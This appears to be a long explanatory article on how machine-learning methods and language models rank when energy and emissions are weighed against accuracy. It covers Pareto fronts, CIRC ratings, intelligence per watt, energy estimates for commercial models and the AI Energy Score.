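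The search itself uses energy, so it saves energy overall only if the model is used enough afterwards. In a simpler experiment, ECOpt searched only for the batch size that made Gemma 3 4B most efficient. It found that a batch size of 831 gave 38 times as many tokens per joule as a batch size of one. The search used 18.61 Wh, and at a saving of 13.95 joules per token, it would take about 4,800 tokens to recover that energy. A developer who already used large batches would save much less.

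A budget can also set the price automatically. One version of the system that Sheshanarayana and colleagues designed for choosing a language model for each request has a carbon budget for the last 100 requests. For each model that is accurate and fast enough, it adds up three penalties: one for the predicted chance of a wrong answer, one for delay, and one for emissions. It then picks the model with the lowest total. The emissions penalty is:

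**price × predicted emissions ÷ budget per request**

After each request, the system raises the weight on emissions if recent emissions are over budget and lowers it if they are under, but never below zero. If emissions are 20% over, the weight rises by 0.01. Suppose the budget is 1 gram per request and the weight on wrong answers is 1. When the weight on emissions is 0.2, an extra gram counts as much as a 20-percentage-point fall in the predicted chance of a correct answer. The operator chooses the budget, and the weight on emissions then depends on the requests and the grid.

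### What about the methods that are not on the front?

The main objection to a Pareto front is that it gives too little information about the methods being compared. Mehditabar and colleagues complain that it highlights the methods on it and ignores all others, that it gives no way to compare two points, and that the methods on it can differ greatly in overall quality. Sudhi and colleagues add that a method just behind the front looks no better than one far behind it. They prefer the CIRC ratings, which give Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B the same 4 out of 5.

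The complaint about near misses is fair if a paper lists only the methods on the front, but this is easy to fix by publishing every method's figures and its distance from the front. In the first table, this distance is how far a model's accuracy falls below that of the best model that uses no more energy. It is 1.0 point for Qwen3 4B, 6.0 points for Qwen3 1.7B and 14.4 points for Gemma 3 4B. These distances distinguish near misses from poor choices without any weighting of accuracy against energy.

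The models on the front are also very unequal. Llama 3.2 1B gets most of the medical questions wrong and is on the front only because it uses the least energy. Requiring a minimum accuracy would remove it, but somebody has to choose the minimum.

Ranking the members requires a similar decision, because each is better than the others on one measure and worse on the other. CIRC weights the two ranges equally. Among the 26 medical models, this puts the fine-tuned Qwen3 14B, the most accurate, at a distance of 1.000 from the ideal. Gemma 3 270M without fine-tuning, which does no better than guessing, is at 1.001. Both get a rating of 2. Few hospitals would consider the two equally good, but the rating alone doesn't show how the models differ.

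Readers can use the front to make that judgement themselves, in terms of money per correct answer. Qwen3 14B answers about 390 more of the roughly 4,900 medical questions correctly than Llama 3.1 8B does, and uses about half a cent more electricity at the US price used earlier. Anyone who chooses Llama 3.1 8B only to save on electricity is therefore valuing an extra correct medical answer at about a thousandth of a cent or less.

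## How much do rankings between methods change?

In six published comparisons with enough numbers to check, the share of method pairs that change places when ranked by efficiency instead of accuracy ranges from 13% to 100%, which is a complete reversal. The most accurate method keeps first place in only one of the six.

### Counting the pairs that swap

We can measure how much a ranking changes by counting the pairs of methods whose order differs between the accuracy and efficiency rankings. The two rankings are identical if no pairs differ, and one is the reverse of the other if every pair does. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half the pairs.

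*Towards Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* describes a small experiment that trained six image networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny photographs of ten kinds of object. It used CodeCarbon to estimate the emissions from preparing the data, training and testing. Training produced nearly all the emissions.

| Network | Accuracy (%) | Emissions (g) | Points per gram |
|---|---|---|---|
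| U-Net | 84 | 1.76 | 47.7 |
| EfficientNet | 81 | 4.67 | 17.3 |
| Simple convolutional network | 80 | 6.02 | 13.3 |
| VGG16 | 83 | 8.22 | 10.1 |
| ResNet | 90 | 12.34 | 7.3 |
| VGG19 | 78 | 15.64 | 5.0 |

Six networks make 15 pairs. In nine of them, one network is more accurate and emits less, so any sensible measure ranks it higher. In the other six, the more accurate network emits more. The plain ratio ranks the less accurate network higher in all six, and ResNet falls from first place to fifth.

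Four other sources allow the same count. *Towards Eco-Friendly Cybersecurity* (K C, Zamil and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of spotting attacks in network traffic. *Ensembles at Any Cost?* (Nitschke, Wegmeth and Beel, 2026) tested whether it is worth combining recommender systems, which suggest films or products, into groups called ensembles. *Active Learning of Approximate LLM Ranking for Energy-Efficient Retrieval of Long Queries* (2026) varied how many times a search system calls a language model. Mehditabar and colleagues tested 22 language models on writing code and on describing it. Their table gives only normalised values, which can't be used for a plain ratio, so the count for these models uses the distance on which their CIRC rating is based.

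| Comparison | Pairs | Trade-offs | Swaps | First by accuracy | First by efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image networks | 15 | 6 | 6 | ResNet | U-Net |
| Network security (four methods) | 6 | 4 | 4 | XGBoost | Logistic regression |
| Document search (three settings) | 3 | 3 | 3 | Most use of the language model | Least use of it |
| Recommenders (seven small comparisons) | 15 | 15 | 15 | An ensemble, each time | The single model, each time |
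| Writing code | 225 | 98 | 30 | Seed-Coder-8B | Seed-Coder-8B |
| Describing code | 226 | 148 | 77 | granite-8b | deepseek-coder-1.3b |

(The code counts leave out pairs with equal published accuracy. Rounding in the published figures could change a few of the others.)

In the first four comparisons, the plain ratio reversed all 28 trade-offs, so each ranking by efficiency was the same as the ranking by energy or emissions alone. CIRC, which gives accuracy more influence, reversed 31% of the trade-offs for writing code and 52% for describing it.

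The recommender result is less dramatic than it looks, because Nitschke and colleagues' tables show selected ensembles, all of which are more accurate than the best single model and use more energy. Every pair therefore already involved a trade-off between accuracy and energy.

### Nearly equal accuracy, very different energy

A change of ranking is most convincing when two methods are about equally accurate but one uses many times more energy, because almost any formula then gives the same ranking. The clearest case comes from *Green Recommender Systems* (2025), which ran 23 recommender models on 13 datasets and measured the whole computer's electricity use with a smart plug.

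Deep-learning recommendation models used 0.68 kWh per run on average, and older methods used 0.09 kWh. The deep models had no better average score on nDCG, which measures how close to the top of a list a model places the items a user likes. Two of the three best models were nearest-neighbour methods, which base recommendations on similar users or items. One of these, UserKNN, scored 1.7 on a normalised scale and used 0.03 kWh. The other top model, a deep network called MacridVAE, scored 1.8 and used 1.79 kWh, about 60 times as much as UserKNN.

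The study used each model's default settings, so tuning might well raise MacridVAE's score and could end its near-tie with UserKNN in accuracy. UserKNN would probably still be more efficient, though. Trying 16 settings with five repeats would use about 143 kWh for MacridVAE and 2.4 kWh for UserKNN. Even under a formula that raises accuracy to the tenth power, MacridVAE would need an nDCG about 50% higher than UserKNN's to make up for using 60 times the energy.

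A model that takes more energy to train can still use less in total if its predictions take less energy. In *Green Recommender Systems*, training used 1.75 kWh for MacridVAE and 0.0004 kWh for SVD, an older method. Making predictions for every user then used 0.04 kWh for MacridVAE and 0.28 kWh for SVD, so MacridVAE's total drops below SVD's after about seven rounds of predictions. On these averages, it never drops below UserKNN's, because UserKNN used less energy for its whole run than MacridVAE used for predictions alone.

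Which model uses more energy also depends on the dataset. On average, MacridVAE used about 15 times as much energy as LightGCN, another deep model. But its lowest figure on any dataset was 0.0006 kWh, and LightGCN's was 0.0008 kWh, so MacridVAE used less on at least one dataset.

The choice of computer can affect energy use as much as the choice of method. The same set of experiments used 0.33 kWh on a workstation with an Nvidia graphics card and 0.03 kWh on a MacBook Pro, which took about three times as long. That tenfold gap is larger than the average gap between deep and older methods. Running the deep models on the laptop and the older ones on the workstation could reverse the result.

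Nitschke and colleagues found equally lopsided trade-offs without deep learning. They ran 93 experiments on four datasets, again measuring energy with a smart plug. In the rating tasks below, the system predicts how many points a user will give an item, and the gain is the reduction in its typical error. In the ranking tasks, the gain is the increase in nDCG.

| Task | Gain over best single model | Extra energy |
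|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M, rating | 1.0% | 19% |
| MovieLens-100K, ranking | 5.7% | 103% |
| MovieLens-1M, ranking | 5.7% | 274% |
| Anime, rating | 1.2% | 2,001% |
| ModCloth (clothing), rating | 0.9% | 3,550% |

The last figure comes from their results table and is higher than the 2,549% they report as the maximum. On the Anime data, every ranking ensemble ran out of memory, so the single model ranked first by default.

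Their energy figures also seem to be about a thousand times too low. They report that training one model on MovieLens-100K and making its predictions used 0.0018 Wh, which their computer would use in under a tenth of a second while idle. The unit was probably meant to be kWh, since *Green Recommender Systems* gives an average of 0.0018 kWh for the same dataset. This mistake doesn't affect the percentages, but it makes the published emissions wrong.

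Language models can differ as widely. Among 15 configurations on a summarising task, *HoliBench* (2026) found that those with similar accuracy differed up to 12-fold in energy use. A good score doesn't always take a lot of energy. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of German public-sector tasks, the fifth-best of 39 models was also among the eight that used the least energy.

### The same 22 code models on two tasks

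Mehditabar and colleagues chose popular open models with up to 9 billion parameters. For writing code, they used 150 problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark and counted a problem as solved if the model's first program passed the tests. For describing code, they used 500 functions from the CodeXGLUE benchmark and compared each model's description with a reference text. They ran every model three times on each task and tracked energy with CodeCarbon.

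On writing code, the ranking changed little because one model did well on both accuracy and energy use. Seed-Coder-8B-Instruct had a normalised accuracy of 1.00, compared with 0.58 for the next model, and used less energy than 15 of the other 21. It scored 5 on both CIRC and OTER, the rating that compares a model's accuracy with the trend. Of the 30 pairs that swapped order, 22 involved Yi-Coder-9B or deepseek-coder-6.7b-base, which used a lot of energy for middling accuracy.

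On describing code, the most accurate model was granite-8b-code-base-4k, and only Yi-Coder-9B used more energy. The small model deepseek-coder-1.3b-base ranked first on CIRC, with an accuracy of 0.70 and an efficiency of 0.81, but its accuracy on writing code was only 0.10. The share of pairs that swapped rose from 13% to 34% between the two tasks, even though the models, machine and formula were the same. An efficiency ranking for one task is therefore weak evidence about the ranking for another.

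No two models changed order between CIRC and OTER on writing code, although the two measures gave different ratings to 18 of the 22 models. OTER's rating was one point lower for 16 of those models and two points lower for the other two.

For the task of describing code, the ratings differed for only 11 models, but 13 pairs changed order. Ten of those pairs involved granite-8b, which got a 2 on CIRC because of its energy use and a 5 on OTER because it was far more accurate than the trend predicted. A user would probably reject it based on CIRC alone but might well choose it based on OTER alone.

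The team also divided the models into three size groups to check whether small models got better ratings. They found no significant difference for either rating on either task, with p-values from 0.17 to 0.97. (A p-value is the chance of seeing differences at least this large if size had no effect.) Bigger models were not always more accurate, since the Qwen2.5-Coder model with 7 billion parameters was less accurate at writing code than the versions with 3 billion and 1.5 billion.

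However, a test on 22 models could easily miss a moderate effect of size. For describing code, the average CIRC rating falls from 2.8 for models with under 3 billion parameters to 2.3 for those with 7 billion or more. On this evidence, size predicts these ratings poorly, but it may still affect them. An effect could also be missed because a larger model that is more accurate but uses more energy may get the same rating as a smaller one.

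### Swaps that depend on the formula

Some ranking changes disappear when the formula gives accuracy more weight. For the six image networks, we can raise accuracy to a power τ before dividing by emissions, just as Greeness does before dividing by energy. With τ = 2, all six swaps remain. With τ = 10, only two remain: U-Net still ranks above ResNet, and EfficientNet still ranks above VGG16. ResNet moves up from fifth place to second.

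U-Net's first place depends little on the formula, since ResNet overtakes it only when τ reaches about 28. The design of the experiment is a bigger concern, because each network ran only once, on the processor of one desktop computer. VGG16 and VGG19 usually exceed 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when well tuned, so their scores of 83% and 78% suggest that the training didn't suit them. The sevenfold gap in emissions between U-Net and ResNet is too large to be normal variation between runs, but the order of accuracy in the middle of the table could easily change.

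A plain ratio does not show the most useful result of the document-search comparison. The system finds documents for long queries and uses a DeepSeek language model to judge some of them. Accuracy is the share of the top ten results that are relevant.

| Calls to the language model | Energy per query | Relevant results in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 215 kJ | 3.88 |
| 100 | 430 kJ | 4.56 |
| About 3,000 (full reranking) | 12,900 kJ | 5.25 |

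(The number of calls for full reranking is an estimate from the energy figures.)

Going from 50 calls to 100 adds 0.68 relevant results and uses another 215 kilojoules (kJ). Going from 100 calls to full reranking adds 0.69 but uses another 12,470 kJ, 58 times as much. At 12 cents per kWh, the first step costs less than a cent per query and the second about 42 cents. Many users would therefore choose 100 calls, although it ranks first on neither accuracy nor the plain ratio.

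*Active Learning of Approximate LLM Ranking for Energy-Efficient Retrieval of Long Queries* gives energy figures that are exactly proportional to the number of calls, so they probably leave out the rest of the search system. Adding a fixed amount of energy to every query would favour the settings with more calls. If the rest of the system used another 1,500 kJ per query, for example, 100 calls would beat 50 on the plain ratio as well.

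Some formulas can even reorder methods when only the energy unit changes, as SAM did with the Cityscapes methods.

### Does using more energy make a model more accurate?

An early survey found no steady link between accuracy and energy. If accuracy always rose with energy, every pair of methods would be a trade-off, and a plain ratio of accuracy to energy could reverse the whole ranking. For the survey, Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia wrote to each lead author on 500 papers published from 2012 to 2021, asking for missing training details. They got enough information for 95 models from 77 papers, a response rate of about 15%. They estimated training energy from the rated power of the chips and the training time.

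They then compared emissions with accuracy on four tasks. Models with higher emissions tended to be more accurate only in image classification on ImageNet. The two most accurate of the 35 ImageNet models also had the highest emissions, but the model with the third-highest emissions was only 76% accurate. There was no clear link for the 30 translation models, the 10 that answered questions about a text or the 11 that picked out names. Comparing energy use with accuracy gave a similar pattern, so differences between electricity grids don't explain the result.

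The survey's design makes a link harder to find. All the models did well when they were published, scoring on average within 8% of the best result at the time, so the survey contains few low-energy, inaccurate ones. It also mixes models from nine years of research, and a later model may be both more accurate and more efficient because methods improved in between. When Yang and colleagues ran 1,200 ImageNet classifiers on the same chips, each further step in the best accuracy took about ten times the energy.

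These findings are compatible because reaching the highest accuracy at a given time may take a great deal of energy, even if many other models use as much and do worse. The survey's finding therefore supports checking for models that use more energy than they need, but it's weak evidence that high accuracy takes little energy.

### When the accuracy figures are the problem

The choice of accuracy measure sometimes affects rankings more than the choice of efficiency formula. *An Empirical Benchmark of Deep Time-Series Models for Smart Meter Energy Forecasting* (2026) compared deep networks with simple methods for predicting household electricity use. The deep networks were clearly better on the usual measures, including average error, but a forecast that repeats an earlier day's values had a lower percentage error than most of the deep networks. The paper's explanation is that when consumption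 is low, even a small error is a large percentage of it.

That study reports running time rather than energy, so we can't calculate accuracy per kWh. Repeating old values takes almost no computation, so this method would probably score highest on any simple ratio of accuracy to energy or carbon. Statistical methods don't always have low emissions, though. In Wang and Zilberman's forecasts, ARIMA emitted far more carbon than XGBoost.

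Medical imaging provides a more serious case. Garrab and Achour (2026), in *Energy and Performance Benchmarking of Deep Learning Models for Breast Cancer Detection*, trained seven networks on 780 ultrasound images and, separately, on about 1,700 microscope images of tissue. They measured emissions with CodeCarbon on one type of GPU but published them only as charts. Their ultrasound table gives two figures that ought to be the same:

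| Network | Accuracy (%) | Weighted recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB4 | 88.89 | 84.76 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 88.89 | 87.61 |
| Swin-Tiny | 87.78 | 90.47 |
| DeiT-Tiny | 86.67 | 92.38 |
| ViT-Tiny | 82.22 | 85.71 |
| ResNet50 | 80.00 | 86.66 |

Weighted recall is the share of each category that a network gets right, averaged in proportion to category size, so it equals accuracy when both are measured on the same images. The columns differ because "accuracy" is the network's best result on the validation images, which the researchers used to decide when to stop training, while the recall appears to come from separate test images. Of the 14 pairs with different accuracies, eight change order between the two columns, even before emissions are considered.

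The test images give a fairer comparison because the researchers didn't use them to guide training. On those images, DeiT-Tiny is the most accurate network and has among the lowest emissions in use, so there is hardly any trade-off between accuracy and emissions. On the validation images, EfficientNetB4 and ConvNeXt-Tiny are the most accurate but emit more, so the choice depends on how much the extra accuracy matters.

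Even DeiT-Tiny's lead is uncertain. The percentages are consistent with a test set of about 105 images, on which it would have classified eight more correctly than EfficientNetB4. That difference is less than twice the combined standard error. The table above omits the seventh network, DenseNet121, because its published figures are inconsistent. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is listed as 89.51%, but it could be no higher than 83.2% given the precision and recall in the same row.

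The tissue images give a firmer result for EfficientNetB4 and ResNet50, which Garrab and Achour both ran in Keras. EfficientNetB4 scored 90.95% and ResNet50 scored 90.50%, a difference of about one image, but ResNet50 had much lower emissions in use. Garrab and Achour ran Swin-Tiny and ConvNeXt-Tiny in PyTorch, so the low emissions they report for those two may partly reflect the software. The test images came from only 12 patients, too few to establish which network would be more accurate in a hospital.

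The network-security comparison is weaker still. K C and colleagues tested five methods on 2,300 records of network traffic and ranked them by F1 score per kWh. XGBoost had the highest F1 score, 0.740, and logistic regression, the simplest method, had 0.615 with about a twenty-fifth of the emissions. But all five methods scored between 0.45 and 0.52 on a standard measure of how well a method separates attacks from normal traffic, where 0.5 means guessing, so the trade-off between F1 score and emissions isn't worth considering.

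The fifth method, Isolation Forest, was right only 22.4% of the time. Because there were only two possible answers, reversing all its predictions would have given 77.6% accuracy, higher than the best in the paper. It still got a high efficiency score because its recorded energy use was very low, as K C and colleagues acknowledge.

The energy figures can't be right either. Dividing the published emissions by the published energy gives about 3.7 million grams per kWh, roughly ten thousand times the figure for the US grid. According to the abstract, an optimised random forest and logistic regression cut energy by more than 40% compared with XGBoost, but in the main results the ordinary random forest emitted 22 times as much as XGBoost. Logistic regression probably used the least energy, since it does by far the least arithmetic, but the comparison gives no reason to use any of these methods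 to detect attacks.

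## How are language models compared on energy today?

Researchers can measure the energy used by language models that they run themselves, but they have to estimate it for commercial models such as GPT and Claude. Some estimates rely on how quickly a service answers, and these can differ severalfold between two models of the same size. Which model ranks first can also depend on whether researchers compare energy per token, per query or per solved task.

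### Accuracy per watt

Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, tested more than 20 small language models on eight accelerators with about a million queries. The models had at most 20 billion active parameters, meaning parameters used for each token. The accelerators ranged from an Apple desktop chip to Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. About half the queries were real ChatGPT prompts, and most of the others were reasoning questions. For the ChatGPT prompts, an answer counted as correct if another language model judged it at least as good as the answer from the much larger Qwen3-235B.

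The study uses two main scores:

**accuracy per watt = average accuracy ÷ average power**

**accuracy per joule = average accuracy ÷ average energy per query**

Accuracy per watt is the "intelligence per watt" of the title. Because accuracy isn't a rate, the measure ignores how long a chip takes to answer. A chip that takes an hour gets the same score as one that takes a second if both draw the same power and are equally accurate. Performance per watt has a similar name but does account for time, because performance is a rate, such as images per second, and dividing it by watts (joules per second) gives images per joule.

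A slow, low-power device can therefore win on accuracy per watt and lose on accuracy per joule. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran the model MiniMax-M2.5 on 80 computer-terminal tasks, using an Apple M4 Max desktop chip and a server with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs:

| | Apple M4 Max | Eight Nvidia H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 37.5 | 39.7 |
| Power (W) | 295 | 1,151 |
| Time per query (s) | 22.3 | 2.0 |
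| Energy per query (kJ) | 6.58 | 2.30 |
| Points per watt | 0.127 | 0.034 |
| Points per kilojoule | 5.7 | 17.3 |

The M4 Max draws about 27% of the power but takes 11 times as long, so each query uses almost three times the energy. Ranking the hardware by power draw therefore gives the opposite order from ranking it by energy per query.

The two scores can also rank models differently on a single chip. Here are two sizes of Qwen3 on Nvidia's B200:

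| Model | Accuracy (%) | Points per watt | Points per kilojoule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.5 | 0.227 | 8.71 |
| Qwen3-32B | 69.5 | 0.275 | 5.91 |

Both models draw about 253 watts, calculated by dividing accuracy by points per watt. Accuracy per watt ranks models that draw the same power by accuracy alone, so the larger model scores higher. The smaller model finishes sooner and uses 44% less energy per query, so it scores higher on accuracy per joule. These two models are an exception to the paper's statement that relative rankings stay the same across its measures.

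Saad-Falcon and colleagues recommend the per-watt score for devices that can shed only a limited amount of heat, and the per-joule score for energy budgets. But a heat limit is a maximum, so a designer could choose the most accurate model that stays under it and answers quickly enough.

### How much has efficiency improved?

To track progress, the study paired each year's best small model with the best local hardware (chips for desktop computers and workstations). The last column below is accuracy divided by points per watt.

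| Year | Model | Hardware | Accuracy (%) | Points per watt | Implied power (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2 | 0.079 | 293 |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7 | 0.180 | 271 |
| 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B | Apple M4 Max | 71.3 | 0.418 | 171 |

Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold in two years. The paper credits better models with a 3.1-fold rise in accuracy and better hardware with a 1.7-fold drop in power.

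Accuracy per joule rose 18-fold in 16 months. Models contributed a factor of 3.1 and hardware a factor of 5.9, because newer chips also answer faster. The accuracy-per-watt figure covers two years, so the yearly rates differ more than the totals: accuracy per watt rose about 2.3-fold a year, and accuracy per joule about 8.7-fold.

The split between models and hardware is rough. The model's share is 3.1 in both cases, which suggests that the hardware's share is everything except accuracy. But a model's design also affects its speed. GPT-OSS-120B uses only a small part of its 120 billion parameters for each token, which would save time on any chip.

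The power figures for the M4 Max are a bigger problem. The table above implies 171 watts, but the study's results for four Qwen3 models on the same chip all imply about 352. Both figures are supposed to cover only the graphics part of the chip. Apple's *Mac Studio power consumption and thermal output (BTU) information* gives a maximum of 145 watts at the wall for a whole computer with the M2 Max, an earlier chip in the series. The M4 Max may well draw more, but 352 watts seems too high.

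At 352 watts, the gain per watt since 2023 would have been 2.6-fold instead of 5.3-fold, and none of it would have come from lower power.

The same doubt affects the comparison between local and data-centre chips. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that the B200 gets 1.4 times as much accuracy per watt as the M4 Max when both run the same Qwen3 model. That difference comes entirely from the power figures, which are 352 watts for the M4 Max and 253 watts for the B200. If the M4 Max drew 171 watts, it would get about 1.5 times as much accuracy per watt as the B200.

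The data-centre chips' lead per joule is more certain. The B200 scores 1.6 to 2.3 times as high as the M4 Max, and the SN40L, a data-centre chip from the company SambaNova, scores 6.5 to 7.4 times as high. These figures are for one query at a time, which suits a personal computer but leaves much of a data-centre chip's capacity unused. When the B200 runs Qwen3-8B on 64 queries at once, it gets 28 times as many points per kilojoule as the M4 Max running one query. If the M4 Max drew only 171 watts, the B200 would still get about 13 times as many.

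In one test, an iPhone 16 Pro beat the M4 Max on both scores. The phone ran a compressed Qwen3-4B at 9.5 watts and took 37 seconds per query, while the M4 Max drew 240 watts and took 3.5 seconds. The phone was 6.5 points less accurate but got about twice as many points per joule. The paper reports that the phone also got about seven times as many points per watt, but dividing the published accuracy by the published power gives almost 22 times as many.

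Small models can save energy even on inefficient chips. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day of 80 million queries, divided among four small models on M4 Max chips and the large Qwen3-235B on a data-centre GPU. Sending each query to the right model would use 80% less energy than sending them all to the large one. A system that chose correctly 80% of the time would save 64%. The researchers attribute the saving to the smaller models rather than to the M4 Max chips.

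### Inferring energy from speed

Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can attach a meter to the machines that run their models. Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues (2025), in *How Hungry is AI?*, estimated the energy of 30 models from how fast they answer. The speeds came from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests commercial AI services. In outline, the formula is:

**energy per query = (wait for first token + answer length ÷ tokens per second) × power per query × data-centre overhead**

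The power used per query is mostly assumed. A server with eight H100 GPUs can draw up to 10.2 kilowatts. For a large model, the calculation assumes that the server runs at roughly half that power and handles eight requests at once, or about 640 watts per request. If the model starts answering after half a second and then writes 300 tokens at 100 tokens per second, the query takes 3.5 seconds and uses 0.62 Wh, or about 0.7 Wh with an overhead factor of 1.12.

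The models date from early 2025 or before, but the method's estimates differ widely between them. For a short question, the estimates include 0.42 Wh for GPT-4o, 7.0 Wh for OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and 23.8 Wh for DeepSeek-R1. For a 10,000-token prompt, they range from 0.34 Wh for the smallest Llama model to 39.2 Wh for o3.

The power per query is about the same for every large model on H100s, so the method ranks those models mainly by response time. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B have the same number of parameters and the same assumed hardware, but their estimates for the long prompt are 11.6 Wh and 1.6 Wh. The most likely reason is that the newer model ran on a faster service, perhaps with different chips.

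A service that answers slowly may still be energy-efficient. GPT-4o mini answered more slowly than the larger GPT-4o, and Jegham and colleagues concluded that OpenAI ran it on older A100 GPUs. On that assumption, the smaller model uses 18% more energy than the larger one on long prompts. But OpenAI might instead have been running GPT-4o mini in large batches, which also slow down each answer. In that case, it could have used much less energy than GPT-4o.

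The paper gives a spread for each estimate, such as 0.92 ± 0.50 Wh for a short question to GPT-4.1. The spread covers variation in speed and in the GPUs' power draw, but not in batch size or choice of hardware. In a separate test of GPT-4o, raising the batch size from four requests at once to eight cut the energy by 45%, and going from eight to 16 cut it by another 43%. The estimate of 0.42 Wh could therefore be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.76 Wh depending on batch size alone.

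### Ranking by data envelopment analysis

Jegham and colleagues ranked the models with data envelopment analysis, which Mehditabar and colleagues rejected for their code models. It scores each method by dividing the method's output by a weighted sum of its inputs. Each method gets whichever weights make its score highest, as long as no method scores above 1 with those weights. A method can therefore score 1 by being the best on a single input, however badly it does on the others.

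A variant called cross-efficiency reduces this problem by also scoring each method with the weights that suit its rivals, and then averaging. Suppose model X scores 60 on a capability test, uses 2 Wh per query and runs in a data centre with an overhead factor of 1.1. Model Y scores 50, uses 1 Wh and has an overhead factor of 1.2. X does best with all the weight on overhead, and Y does best with all of it on energy:

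| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Score with all weight on overhead | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Score with all weight on energy | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.88 |

Y ranks first. Suppose someone adds model Z, which scores 58, uses 3 Wh and has the same overhead factor as X. Nobody would choose Z over X, but Z also does best with all the weight on overhead, so that set of weights now counts twice in the averages. They become 0.87 for X and 0.84 for Y, which puts X first. Cross-efficiency therefore has the same fault as AI-CARE and CIRC, since adding a third model can reverse the order of two others.

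The real ranking used Artificial Analysis's capability index, which combines seven tests, as its output. The inputs were energy per query, data-centre overhead, carbon intensity and two measures of water use. Four of the five describe the data centre rather than the model, and overhead counts twice because the energy figure already includes it.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first with 0.886, followed by OpenAI's o4-mini (high) with 0.867. GPT-4o scored lower than o4-mini, at 0.762, even though o4-mini used three to seven times as much energy per query. The two DeepSeek models came last, with about 0.06 each. Jegham and colleagues attribute this to DeepSeek's inefficient data centres, but they had no data on the centres themselves and used averages for China, so the models' scores partly reflect that assumption.

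### Projecting from open models

In September 2026, the Sustainable AI Group released CLEER (Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range), a method for estimating the energy use of commercial models. The group first measured more than 20 open models, with 20 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, in over 2,400 test runs that varied the hardware, batch size and serving software. CLEER then matches each commercial model to the open models that perform most like it and estimates its energy use from their measured power curves.

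This is a better basis than rated power because the curves come from real machines under realistic loads. The main assumption is that two models that perform alike also use similar amounts of energy. That could easily be wrong for a company with its own software or unusually large batches.

Estimating Gemini's energy use requires a different method, because Google runs it on its own chips and outsiders cannot measure their energy use directly. The estimates start from a figure that Google published and adjust it using Gemini's observed performance and assumptions about how Google runs it. A comparison between Gemini and Claude therefore partly reflects the difference between the two estimation methods.

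These are the main findings:

- For the same task, the choice of model can change energy use more than 30-fold.
- The most capable tier of models uses nearly four times as much energy on average as the lightweight tier.
- In about one in five comparisons, the cheaper model had the higher estimated energy.
- A typical agentic session, in which the model works through many steps, uses 27 times as much energy as a typical chat with the same model.
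- A model's release date has no meaningful relationship with its energy use.

The headline ratios come without error ranges. Even quite a large error in the matching would not eliminate a 30-fold gap. The fourfold gap between tiers is less certain, because changing only the serving software changed one model's energy use 12.5-fold in tests by Delavande and colleagues.

CLEER estimates energy but not accuracy, so a new model that uses as much energy as an old one but solves twice as many problems would look no better in its estimates. Accuracy per kWh may therefore still be improving, despite the finding about release dates.

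Heatmap's *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026) quotes Boris Gamazaychikov, the group's chief executive, as hoping that companies that dispute the estimates will respond with actual data. The method can use such data in place of its estimate for a model.

### Energy for whole tasks

Vals AI, a company that tests language models on professional work, counted the tokens that models wrote while doing 2,157 tasks in fields such as finance, law, healthcare and coding (Fowler, Almatov and Fein, 2026, *Vals Environmental Impacts Report*). It then estimated the energy used with EcoLogits, an open-source program that bases its estimates on the number of tokens and the model's size. The report covers only models whose parameters are public, because companies keep the size of commercial models secret.

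The most accurate of these, Kimi K3, scored 57% and used an estimated 1,700 kWh for the whole set. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored about 53% and used 140 kWh, a twelfth as much. Across all 16 models, the estimates range from 24 to 1,800 kWh.

Kimi K3 solves roughly 86 more tasks than DeepSeek V4 Flash and uses 1,560 kWh more, or about 18 kWh for each extra task. At 12 cents per kWh, each extra task costs a little over $2 in electricity. That would be worth paying for most legal or financial work, even though DeepSeek V4 Flash solves 11 times as many tasks per kWh.

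The estimates have no error range, and they leave out the energy a model uses to read its input. That energy could be large, because an AI agent may reread a long document or its own earlier work at every step. Leaving it out favours models that read a lot and write little. EcoLogits also has to assume what hardware each model runs on.

Fowler and colleagues agree with the Sustainable AI Group that price is a poor guide to energy, but their example is weak. They write that DeepSeek V4 Pro has roughly the same footprint as Kimi K3 at about a sixth of the cost per task. In their own table, however, the two versions of DeepSeek V4 Pro used 460 and 869 kWh, and Kimi K3 used two to four times as much.

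### Stars for energy alone

The AI Energy Score is a label like the ones on household appliances, with one star for the least efficient models and five for the most. Sustainable Brands' *New AI Energy Score Helps Users Rein in Its Negative Impacts* reports that at launch the score covered 166 models and ten tasks, including writing text, summarising and generating images.

The stars measure GPU energy, not accuracy. As Hugging Face explains on the project's site, the stars compare a model only with others on the same task and, for text generation, in the same one of three size classes. A large model can therefore earn five stars while using far more energy than a small model with one star. The label helps someone who has already chosen a model size, but it can't show whether a smaller model would be good enough.

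Like CIRC ratings, the stars depend on which models are compared, because they come from dividing up the range of energy use. Suppose the models in a class use between 1 and 101 Wh on the test, and the range is split into five equal bands of 20 Wh. Models that use 1 Wh and 20 Wh both get five stars. If the 101 Wh model is removed and the next highest uses 26 Wh, each band shrinks to 5 Wh, and the 20 Wh model falls to two stars.

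### Per token, per query or per solved task?

These tools also differ in what they count. The three common units are related like this:

**energy per solved task = energy per token × tokens per answer ÷ share of tasks solved**

Energy per query is the first two terms multiplied together. Three hypothetical models show how each unit can favour a different one:

| | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
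| Energy per token (mWh) | **0.2** | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Tokens per answer | 5,000 | 400 | 400 |
| Energy per query (mWh) | 1,000 | **200** | 400 |
| Share of tasks solved | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Energy per solved task (mWh) | 1,250 | 1,000 | **500** |

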